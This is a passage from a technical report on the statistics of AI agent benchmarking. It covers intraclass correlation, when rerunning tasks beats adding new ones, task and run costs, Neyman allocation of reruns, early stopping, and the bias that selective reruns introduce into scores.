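By comparison, doubling the number of tasks narrows the interval by 29% at any ICC, and using five times as many narrows it by 55%. At an ICC of 0.75, doubling the number of tasks narrows the interval more than any number of reruns would.

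### Measurements on GAIA and FRAMES

In late 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC of AI systems with and without web search on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning, calculation and tools, and come in three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require information from several documents. The researchers used all 165 GAIA validation questions for their main comparison and a random 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, and mostly ran each question 64 times. They ran OpenAI's o4-mini deep research only eight times per question because of its cost.

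The table shows their GAIA results for two OpenAI models with web search.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: score | GPT-5: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. The ceiling across both benchmarks therefore ranged from about 1.3 to 3.3.

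An evaluator can use the ICC to decide how to divide a budget, but it is a poor measure of an agent's reliability because it also depends on how much the tasks differ. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, yet the published figures imply that GPT-5's results varied more from run to run, with a within-task variance of about 0.09 compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed nearly every task, which left little variance between tasks or between runs.

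Their method also overestimates the ICC when there are few runs. Observed success rates differ between tasks partly because of luck, so their variance is σ_b² + σ_w²/R, and the researchers did not subtract σ_w²/R. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and advise at least 32 runs for complex reasoning tasks. Most of the fall comes from the bias, which a small correction would remove and which is already less than 0.01 with 64 runs.

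Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 tasks run four times each with 10 tasks run 40 times each, and find that the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks. They assume that σ_b² is five times σ_w², which corresponds to an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. This assumption matters little, because the standard error is still 61% lower with 100 tasks at their lowest measured ICC, 0.304. At that ICC, the variance is 0.00478 for 100 tasks and 0.0321 for 10 tasks, in units of the single-run variance.

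If there are 400 tasks, running each of them once is a better use of 400 runs than either option. It would reduce the standard error by a further 28% at an ICC of 0.304 and 45% at 0.774.

Elsewhere, the paper recommends the pooled standard error formula, √(m(1−m)/(nR)), which ignores the clustering shown in its own decomposition. For GPT-5 on GAIA's middle level, this formula would give a 95% interval of 1.3 points either side of the score. The results table gives 9.3 points either side, which agrees with the decomposition, so the formula's interval is about seven times too narrow for the task-population score.

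### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the ceiling directly in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which they posted in June and have since revised. They tested 16 language models from five providers on the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, and submitted the solutions to the site's own judge. They ran each model on every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. They dropped one problem for which a model's requests had returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

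With the detailed prompt, the median ICC was 0.744, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. These medians exclude two models with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for a typical model by only 14%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ceiling, 1.71, and its interval would narrow by 23%. The minimal prompt gave a similar median ceiling of 1.29.

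The ceilings are low because results on most problems did not vary between runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so reruns could reduce uncertainty only on the remaining fifth.

Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling a model's 495 runs and treating them as independent typically gives a 95% interval about half the correct width for the task-population score and twice the correct width for the fixed-benchmark score. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for the task-population score and 4.1 points for the fixed-benchmark score.

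With correct intervals for the population score, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate, including all the pairs within the top three. The data could separate only the three pairs with the largest gaps, roughly 7 to 8 points. A gap of 5.5 points was not enough, even with five runs per problem and both models tested on the same problems. More runs would have helped a little, but the main obstacle was that there were only 99 problems.

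### Whether agents have higher ceilings

Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that write a solution in one reply. They say the ceiling may have been low because many of the problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and because the temperature was below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated attempts.

Temperature can greatly change how much of the error comes from run-to-run variation and how much from the choice of tasks. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures. Run-to-run variation was the larger source of error at 0.8 and the choice of questions was the larger source at 0.2, but the total error was about the same. Miller's example of a true-or-false test shows how this can happen. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to 0 turns every probability above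 one half into 1 and every other into 0. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged and reruns can no longer reduce it.

Even on tests that don't involve agents, ceilings can be much higher than on LeetCode. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times per question at temperature 0.7. Their standard errors imply a ceiling of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 4 for the smaller Ministral 8B on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. With a ceiling of 4, reruns can halve the interval's width.

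A simple comparison for agents is the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure in five runs. This share was about 20% for Zhou and colleagues' models. In the SWE-bench Verified experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold would solve 76.2% of tasks at least once in five runs and 49.1% every time, which leaves 27% with mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the share is 37%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a GLM-5.1 coding agent had mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases, or 50%. But the researchers chose a mid-range model to expose variation, so the share is probably lower for a typical agent.

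The variation between passes in Bjarnason and colleagues' study also gives a rough estimate of the ICC. With 500 tasks, σ_w² is 500 times the variance of the score between passes, and σ_b² is m(1−m) minus σ_w². At the models' recommended temperatures, the ICC is between 0.74 and 0.82 in nano-agent and between 0.46 and 0.50 in R2E-Gym. With only ten passes, any one estimate of σ_w² could easily be wrong by half. But all three models had a lower ICC in R2E-Gym, the more elaborate scaffold, so the ICC seems to depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

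Lowering the temperature does not necessarily bring agents closer to the LeetCode results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that within-task variance did not fall toward zero with the temperature, although Zhou and colleagues expect it to. In *WatchPoint*, too, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0 with one model, and 12.7% of 820 did so with another. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p_i(1−p_i), so σ_w² is half the share of tasks that changed, or about 0.06 in both cases. This is slightly more than the median of 0.05 for the LeetCode models at temperature 0.3. Since σ_b² + σ_w² can't exceed 0.25, the ICC can be at most about 0.77, and it would be lower if the agents' average scores were far from 50%.

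Results on *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, also suggest a fairly low ICC. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold solved 47 of the problems at least once in three runs but only 14 every time. The 33 problems with mixed results imply a within-task variance of about 0.10. The agent's average score was between 23% and 34%, and its ICC between 0.43 and 0.54, depending on how many of the 33 it solved once rather than twice. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the interval for its task-population score by 27% to 35%, roughly as much as running twice as many problems would.

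## When new tasks are expensive or run out

When adding a task costs much more than a run, rerunning an existing task can be a better use of the budget, even though it provides less information than running a new one. The cost of a task includes building and checking it. Some evaluators also pay people to attempt the task to get a human result for comparison.

### The best number of runs per task

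Let c_task be the cost of adding one task and c_run the cost of one run, including grading. A benchmark with n tasks and R runs per task costs n(c_task + R c_run). With a budget B, which is now an amount of money, the evaluator can afford B/(c_task + R c_run) tasks. Putting this number into the formula for the variance of the task-population score gives

Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(c_task + R c_run)/B

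Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R. The term σ_b² c_run R grows with R because money spent on reruns buys fewer tasks. The term σ_w² c_task/R shrinks because extra runs average out luck without the expense of another task. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so the best number of runs is

R* = √(σ_w² c_task / (σ_b² c_run))

Zhou and colleagues apply this formula, which comes from the theory of two-stage sampling, to their LeetCode results. The median variances there give σ_w²/σ_b² = 0.28, equivalent to an ICC of 0.78. R* then passes 1 when a task costs about 3.5 runs. But an evaluator can't run every task 1.2 times, and going from R runs to R + 1 lowers the variance only if

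c_task/c_run > R(R + 1) × σ_b²/σ_w²

For a second run, the right-hand side is 2/0.28, so two runs beat one only when a task costs more than about seven runs.

The threshold is much lower when results vary more from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, which corresponds to a variance ratio of 2.3. At that ratio, two runs per task beat one once adding a task costs more than about 0.9 times as much as a run. With an ICC of 0.5, the threshold is the cost of two runs.

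The next table gives the best whole number of runs per task for each ICC. It also shows how much wider the confidence interval would be with one or five runs per task on the same budget.

| Cost of a task, in runs | ICC 0.78: best R | One run | Five runs | ICC 0.304: best R | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | best | 57% wider | 2 | 1% wider | 17% wider |
| 10 | 2 | 1% wider | 8% wider | 5 | 29% wider | best |
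| 100 | 5 | 8% wider | best | 15 | 58% wider | 7% wider |
| 1,000 | 17 | 11% wider | 1% wider | 48 | 73% wider | 16% wider |

Using half or twice the optimal number of runs per task, R*, widens the interval by at most about 6%, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs are best when a problem costs about as much as 88 runs. If problems turned out to be ten times as expensive, five runs would give an interval 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if they were a tenth as expensive, 9% wider. A single run per task is riskier when the ICC is low, because it can waste much of the budget.

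Two adjustments matter in practice. If A agents will use the same tasks, each agent bears only c_task/A, which lowers R* by a factor of √A. If the aim is to compare two agents on the same tasks, much of the between-task variance cancels. With equal variances and a correlation r between the agents' success probabilities, R* becomes

√(σ_w² c_task / (2σ_b²(1 − r) c_run))

At r = 0.5, the best number of runs per task is the same as for a single agent. At r = 0.9, it is 2.2 times as large, so closely related agents justify more reruns.

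### What runs and tasks cost

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run the OpenHands agent once through each of five software and assistant benchmarks. Dividing each cost by the number of tasks in the benchmark gives the cost per run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
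| SWT-bench | 500 | $1.47 | $0.92 | $1.62 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |
| GAIA | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $4.39 | $2.81 | $1.24 |

A full pass cost between $64 and $2,270. In other collections of results, average costs are similar but the range is very wide. The 21,730 runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) finds that the cost per run on that leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the agent.

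Longer tasks cost far more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), evaluating an agent on PaperBench, where it tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper. The $475 includes $66 for a language model to grade the attempt. A stronger grader would cost about $830 per paper, more than the attempt itself. One run of MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many other software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task. A cap makes reruns affordable, but it can lower p_i, and the evaluator then gets a precise score for a more restricted agent.

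Prices for building tasks are harder to find. Barber and Denain gathered figures from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build tasks for training AI models. Several gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, and one said $20,000 was possible but rare. Exclusive rights, which the maker of a private benchmark would want, cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, so spending more may not be enough to get them quickly.

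Environments can add a large fixed cost. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, so the first task is very expensive and the next ones are fairly cheap. These later tasks may resemble each other, however, which would make them less informative. Coding benchmarks more often have a separate environment for each task, because setting up a copy of a software project costs relatively little.

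At $1.50 per run, a task that costs $200 to $2,000 to build costs as much as about 130 to 1,300 runs. With Zhou and colleagues' variance ratio, an evaluator who built tasks to test a single agent should run each task between 6 and 19 times. If the evaluator spread the building cost over 20 agents, the best number would fall to between one and four. On a benchmark like PaperBench, where a run costs $475, even a $2,000 task costs only as much as about four runs, and one run per task would be best.

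Human baselines can raise the cost of a task further. Clark (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed one MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and the research organisation METR, which built the benchmark together, estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder reports that METR valued human work at $150 an hour in another study. At that rate and 40 hours a week, paying one person to do the task would cost $12,000 to $102,000, the price of about 50 to 400 runs. With a variance ratio of 0.28, that would justify 4 to 11 runs per task.

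A smaller project shows the same trade-off. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 web-security challenges, after first solving each one by hand. They ran four agents three times on each challenge, at an average of $0.59 to $1.43 per run. For their simplest GPT-5 agent, which cost $0.90 per run, the published results imply a variance ratio of about 0.45. If preparing a challenge took $100 of the researchers' time, or $25 for each of the four agents, the best number of runs per challenge would be three or four, close to what they chose. They ran a fifth agent, Claude Code, only once per challenge because its usage limit allowed about three challenges a day.

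All these calculations assume that every task has the same price and every run has the same price. Zhou and colleagues call their result illustrative for this reason. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adds that run costs measured on a sample of tasks may not reflect the cost of the full benchmark.

### When no unused tasks remain

Many evaluators use a published benchmark and have no plans to extend it. The tasks already exist, so c_task is zero, but there are only N of them. An evaluator who wants the fixed-benchmark score should still cover every task first. With n randomly chosen tasks, the variance is about

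Var = σ_b²(1/n − 1/N) + σ_w²/(nR)

The first term disappears when n = N.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks with σ_b² = 0.15 and σ_w² = 0.10, using 100 runs to test 50 tasks twice each gives a standard error of 5.0 points for the fixed-benchmark score, while running all 100 tasks once gives 3.2 points. If the budget allows another 100 runs, running every task a second time lowers the error to 2.2 points.

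Reruns reduce the standard error of the task-population score less. In the same example, it is 5.0 points after one pass, 4.5 after two and 3.9 after unlimited passes. If a run costs $3, a second pass costs $300. Adding 25 new tasks instead would reduce the variance by as much. To do that for $300, the evaluator could spend $12 on each new task, including $3 for a run. That leaves $9 to build the task, far below the prices that Barber and Denain report.

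Even when a benchmark has no new tasks left, rerunning the existing ones may add very little precision. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use. The agent completed 42 tasks in every run, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks in none. These results imply an ICC of about 0.93, though this estimate is rough because only two tasks had mixed results. Unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error of the task-population score only from 4.7 to 4.6 points.

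Evaluators with small, expensive task collections rerun their tasks. Epoch AI ranks agents on 30 MirrorCode tasks (15 programs, each in two programming languages) and runs every task three times, with a limit of seven days per attempt. To estimate how long a task agents can complete, METR compared their results with human completion times, running each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Both choices make sense when another task would require weeks of human work.

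A collection of tasks can also run out because agents have become too good for it. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The following month, a progress report from METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. When an agent succeeds at almost every task, more runs can measure its failure rate more precisely but can't show how much harder a task it could manage. Measuring that requires longer tasks, even if they are expensive.

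### How many tasks it takes to choose between two agents

An evaluator may not need the whole benchmark to decide which of two agents is better. Huang (2026) tested this in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* by replaying published results. For each pair of agents, Huang went through the tasks in many different orders, stopped after a fixed share of them, and checked whether the partial results supported the same conclusion as the full results.

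The partial evaluation could find that one agent led by more than a chosen threshold, find that it did not, or leave the comparison unresolved. A share of tasks was sufficient if it met three conditions. The rate of wrong conclusions had to be at most 5% in each direction. At most 5% of cases could reach a conclusion before the sample included every group of tasks (every software project, for example) roughly in proportion to its size. At most 25% of comparisons could remain unresolved.

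The table shows the smallest share that was sufficient among those tested, in steps of five percentage points up to 95%. AppWorld tests agents on operating apps through code, tau-bench tests them on customer service, and SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
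| AppWorld | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | none | 55% | 35% |

The two SWE-bench collections needed large shares of their tasks because too many comparisons were unresolved, not because too many were wrong. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the error rates were already within the limits, but 94% of comparisons remained unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks.

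The coverage rule probably explains much of the contrast with AppWorld. About 70% of pairs differed by more than 10 points on both AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, so the agents were about equally easy to tell apart. But on SWE-bench, the method leaves a comparison unresolved until the sample covers all 12 projects, which vary greatly in size. When Huang relaxed the rule by one task per project, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead. An evaluator with a looser coverage rule might need far fewer tasks than the table suggests.

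Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but the sample never covered the three domains properly. It gave the wrong conclusion in both cases where one agent led by more than 10 points.

The study measures agreement with the full results, which can themselves be wrong about which agent is better. Each record contains one result per agent and task, and with a threshold of zero, a single task can decide the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation between passes of seven or eight tasks. A second pass could therefore reverse many close comparisons, and some of the tasks that Huang's method requires only help to reproduce chance results from the first pass. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that even complete results often fail to separate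 agents. It ordered the agents on seven benchmarks so that score and cost both rose at each step, and 27 of the 35 steps were statistically unresolved.

### Stopping runs early

Evaluators can also save money by stopping some runs early. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on other agents' past runs on the same benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their system, EarlyEval, applies both after each step of a new run. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result. A typical sign of failure is that the agent repeats the same edit while the error message stays the same.

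On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. It saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 cut the number of steps by 63% instead of 26%, but the average change in score rose to 4.1 points.

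If stopping early makes runs 30% cheaper, the same money pays for 43% more of them. Using the extra runs on existing tasks that the agent has not attempted would narrow the confidence interval by about 16%. But prediction errors can shift the score in one direction, and adding tasks or runs doesn't average that out. A shift of about one point matters little when the standard error is three points, but it matters much more to a developer who has paid for nine passes to detect a two-point improvement.

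The method also works less well on unfamiliar agents. On Terminal-Bench, when the training data included no runs with the same scaffold, at most 77% of predicted successes were correct at any threshold that stopped more than 1% of runs. Predictions of failure were more reliable and were correct at least 87% of the time. Because the classifiers learn from earlier runs on the same benchmark, an evaluator who has just written new tasks must first pay for complete runs on them.

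## Which tasks to rerun

When an evaluator has run every task in a benchmark and has no new ones to add, reruns help estimate the fixed-benchmark score only on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The usual approach of repeating the whole benchmark therefore wastes runs on the other tasks.

### The best split when the success probabilities are known

Suppose task i gets R_i runs. The evaluator finds the success rate on each task and averages the n rates. The variance of this estimate of the fixed-benchmark score is

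Var = (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1−p_i)/R_i

One more run on task i lowers its term in the sum by

p_i(1−p_i) / (R_i(R_i + 1))

If this gain is larger for one task than for another, moving a run from the second task to the first reduces the variance. In the best split, the gains are therefore about equal. Since the gain is roughly p_i(1−p_i)/R_i², R_i has to be proportional to √(p_i(1−p_i)), the standard deviation of a single run. This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934 for surveys that sample from several groups.

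If a run on task i costs c_i dollars, the evaluator should choose the number of runs, R_i, so that the last dollar spent on each task yields the same gain. This makes R_i proportional to √(p_i(1−p_i)/c_i). For two tasks with the same p_i, if runs on one cost four times as much, that task gets half as many runs.

Suppose an evaluation has a budget of 40 runs and four tasks with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the first two tasks and about 0.1 for the others, so the ideal split is about 17, 17, 3 and 3 runs. With ten runs per task, the score has a standard error of 5.7 points. The ideal split reduces it to 4.7 points and cuts the variance by about 31%. An even split would need 58 runs to reach the same standard error.

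The ideal number of runs changes slowly with p_i in the middle of its range, so a task with p_i = 0.9 should still get 60% as many runs as one with p_i = 0.5. Large savings are possible only when many tasks have probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Ndzomga also favours tasks with pass rates near 50%, because they give the most information about ability, but measures those rates across many agents.

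A simple procedure finds the best whole-number split. The evaluator starts with one run per task, then gives each further run to the task where it would reduce the variance most. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives a short proof that this is optimal. The total reduction in variance is the sum of the reductions from each run, and every further run on a task reduces it by less than the one before, so choosing the largest reduction each time gives the largest total. In the example, both of the 50% tasks reach seven runs before either of the others gets a second.

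### Learning the probabilities from the same budget

The evaluator doesn't know the p_i, and estimating them uses runs from the same budget. An obvious solution is to run every task a few times, estimate each standard deviation from the results, and divide the remaining runs based on those estimates. *Position* (2025) proposes this two-step procedure for repeated queries to a language model.

But a few runs often give the same result by chance. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, four runs will all succeed or all fail 41% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the task gets no further runs even though its outcome is uncertain.

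Morikawa and colleagues show how much error this can add. They estimated the error rate of a text classifier on a large set of online comments, which they divided into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The ideal split of 2,000 labels put 703 in the least confident group. A rule that always used its current estimates put 1,506 there, and its mean squared error was 34 times that of the ideal split. The two-step procedure's error was 16 times the ideal, while an equal split's was only 1.2 times. Before each decision, their own method randomly draws a plausible variance for each group, so it keeps sampling groups that have few labels so far. Its error was within 8% of the ideal.

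The problem also arises with outcomes other than success or failure. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) studied experiments that compare two treatments. They found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split, however large the main experiment. This happens when outcomes vary by similar amounts in the two groups or when extreme values are common. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to trusting a small estimate.

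### A pilot, a shared prior and a fixed weight

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method for evaluations with a modest number of runs per task.

1. **Run an even pilot.** Every task gets the same number of runs, m. With an average budget of 8 runs per task, m is 4. With 64 runs, it is 16 or 17.

2. **Estimate each task's variance with a shared prior.** The method assumes that the agent's success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The distribution has a mean, ξ, and a spread, δ, which is the same quantity as the intraclass correlation (ICC). All the pilot results together show which values of ξ and δ are plausible. With κ = (1−δ)/δ, a task with S successes in m runs has an expected variance of

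   (ξκ + S)((1−ξ)κ + m − S) / ((κ + m)(κ + m + 1))

   which the method averages over the plausible values of ξ and δ. The result is never zero, so a task with only successes or only failures stays in play. If ξ and δ are both 0.5, a task with four successes in four runs should get 60% as many of the later runs as a task with two. If δ is 0.75, the figure falls to 38%, because a high ICC makes it more likely that four identical results reflect a stable task.

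3. **Divide the remaining runs.** Every task gets one new run. Each further run goes to the task with the largest expected gain, by the whole-number procedure described above.

4. **Combine the two stages with a fixed weight.** The method averages the tasks' success rates separately for the pilot and for the later runs, and the final score is w times the pilot average plus (1−w) times the later average. The weight w is set before the evaluation begins.

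The last step keeps the estimate unbiased. Pilot results affect how many later runs a task gets, but those runs are new, so their expected success rate is still p_i. The weight w doesn't depend on the results, so good or bad luck in the pilot can't change how much the pilot counts.

### How much the method saves

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six Qwen language models and 18 groups of problems in mathematics, science and coding. They recorded 1,024 responses from each model to each of 1,418 problems, 8.7 million in all, and treated the observed success rates as the true p_i. One of the 108 pairings of model and group showed no variation, which left 107. For each, they simulated 8,192 pilots and calculated the variance of the final score.

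The table shows the average reduction in variance compared with an even split of the same number of runs. The pilot sizes and weights come from Shen and colleagues' method. The column for raw pilot estimates shows a version of the method that uses the observed variances without a prior.

| Average runs per task | Pilot runs | Weight w | Shen and colleagues | Raw pilot estimates | All p_i known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
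| 8 | 4 | 0.48–0.49 | 12.8% | 5.7% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 6 | 0.35 | 19.9% | 7.4% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 10 | 0.28–0.29 | 27.0% | 8.1% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 16–17 | 0.22–0.24 | 33.6% | 8.5% | 60.7% |

Allocating runs using the true value of every p_i would cut the variance by about 60%. Even with 64 runs per task, the method achieves little more than half of that reduction. With 8 runs, it achieves about a fifth, and the confidence interval narrows by only 7%.

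Raw estimates do poorly even though the researchers chose the pilot sizes and weights with hindsight. A version with a separate prior for each task, also tuned with hindsight, cut the variance by 10.4% at 8 runs and 33.0% at 64. Most of the improvement over raw estimates therefore comes from using a prior, and sharing it between tasks adds a little more.

The method did worse than an even split in one of the 107 cases, by 2.4% at 16 runs per task and 0.4% at 32. In that case, the model's success probability was below 0.2 or above 0.8 on 96 of 100 mathematics problems. Knowing every p_i would have cut the variance by about 23%, but a short pilot couldn't reliably identify the problems whose results varied most.

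Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time. At 8 runs per task, an evaluation that waited took 34% longer than one that divided its runs evenly among tasks. Shen and colleagues reduced this to 11% by using partial pilot results to start some later runs early, then discarding those that the final split didn't need. A slightly larger even evaluation with about the same precision took 4% longer than the original even one, so it was faster than their method at this budget. At 16 or more runs per task, their method was faster. These times exclude scoring.

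The savings apply almost entirely to the fixed-benchmark score. With σ_b² = 0.15, σ_w² = 0.10 and 8 runs per task, a 12.8% cut in run-to-run variance lowers the variance of the task-population score by just 1%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports much larger savings from a related method developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The method keeps sampling items whose results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. This figure measures how many planned runs an evaluator could skip, whereas Shen and colleagues' figure measures how much more precision the same number of runs can give.

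### Agents get fewer runs

Shen and colleagues used only benchmarks of questions and coding problems that a model answers in a single response. Agents usually get far fewer than 8 runs per task. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent once per task, and Ndzomga notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran each pairing of model and scaffold once per task. Shen and colleagues didn't test budgets below 8 runs, but the gains would probably be even smaller there, since they shrink steadily as the budget falls.

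A single pass gives some information about which tasks to rerun. Suppose an agent scores 80% and its ICC is 0.5. Under the beta model, a task it failed has an expected variance of 0.16, compared with 0.06 for a task it solved, because failure is the more surprising result. Failed tasks should get about 1.6 times as many later runs as solved tasks. For an agent that scores 20%, the solved tasks should get more.

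Results from an earlier version of the agent may be more useful than a pilot, since closely related agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. If 30 of 100 tasks have a success probability of 0.5 and the other 70 have one of 0.01 or 0.99, running each task three times gives a standard error of 1.7 points. If earlier results identify the 30 uncertain tasks, the evaluator can run the other 70 once each and use the remaining 230 runs on the uncertain ones, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. If the new version behaves differently on some tasks, this split becomes less efficient, but the score stays unbiased because the evaluator fixed the number of runs before seeing any new results.

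### How selective reruns bias a score

Many evaluators rerun failed tasks and count a task as solved if either run succeeds. The resulting score is pass@2, which replaces p_i with 1 − (1−p_i)², the probability of at least one success in two runs. The four tasks in the earlier example have a true average of 50%, but rerunning failures this way would give 63% on average. The increase equals the within-task variance, so it is largest for the least consistent agents. More attempts inflate the score further. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run and 52.9% in at least one of five.

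Averaging a task's runs instead of keeping the best one only halves this bias. If the evaluator reruns a task once after a failure and never after a success, the task's expected measured success rate is p_i + p_i(1−p_i)/2. The bias remains because a rerun can offset an unlucky failure but never a lucky success. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves more generally that the overall average is too high when low early results lead to more sampling, and too low when high early results do. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that many standard methods that favour whichever option has done best so far produce averages that are too low.

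Even a rule that treats successes and failures alike can cause bias. Suppose an agent solves a task 90% of the time, and the evaluator runs the task twice, then adds two more runs only if the first two have different results. The expected average over all the runs is 93.6%. For a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, it is 6.4%. These errors cancel if the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of task, but an agent that solves most tasks will score too high. Shen and colleagues' fixed weight prevents this bias.

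Pooling runs from different tasks also skews the score toward the tasks that were run more often. If the four tasks have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.99, the true score is 74.5%. The ideal split of 40 runs is still 17, 17, 3 and 3, but dividing the total number of successes by 40 would give about 57%, because 34 of the runs are on the two harder tasks. The evaluator has to calculate each task's success rate first and then average the four rates.

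Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, can automatically retry a run that ends in an error. *Handling Errors*, part of its documentation, warns that if a bug in the agent causes the errors, the affected tasks get extra chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from the rest. Keeping whichever runs finish first can also bias a score, since quick runs may succeed more or less often than slow ones. Shen and colleagues avoid this by numbering the runs in advance and waiting for the ones they need.

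When evaluators rerun tasks to find failures rather than to estimate a score, it makes sense to favour tasks that fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. They weighted failures by their consequences, from 1 for a task that only looks up information to 5 for one with an irreversible action. With 50 runs, their method found 86% of the weighted failures that an evaluator who already knew every outcome could have found, compared with 25% when the runs were split evenly across tasks. The method keeps rerunning tasks that nearly always fail with serious consequences, while Neyman allocation would give those tasks hardly any reruns. The failure rate in the selected runs is therefore much higher than the agent's true failure rate, and an evaluator who also wants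 a score should calculate it from the same number of runs on every task.

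## Repeating a few tasks to learn how precise the score is

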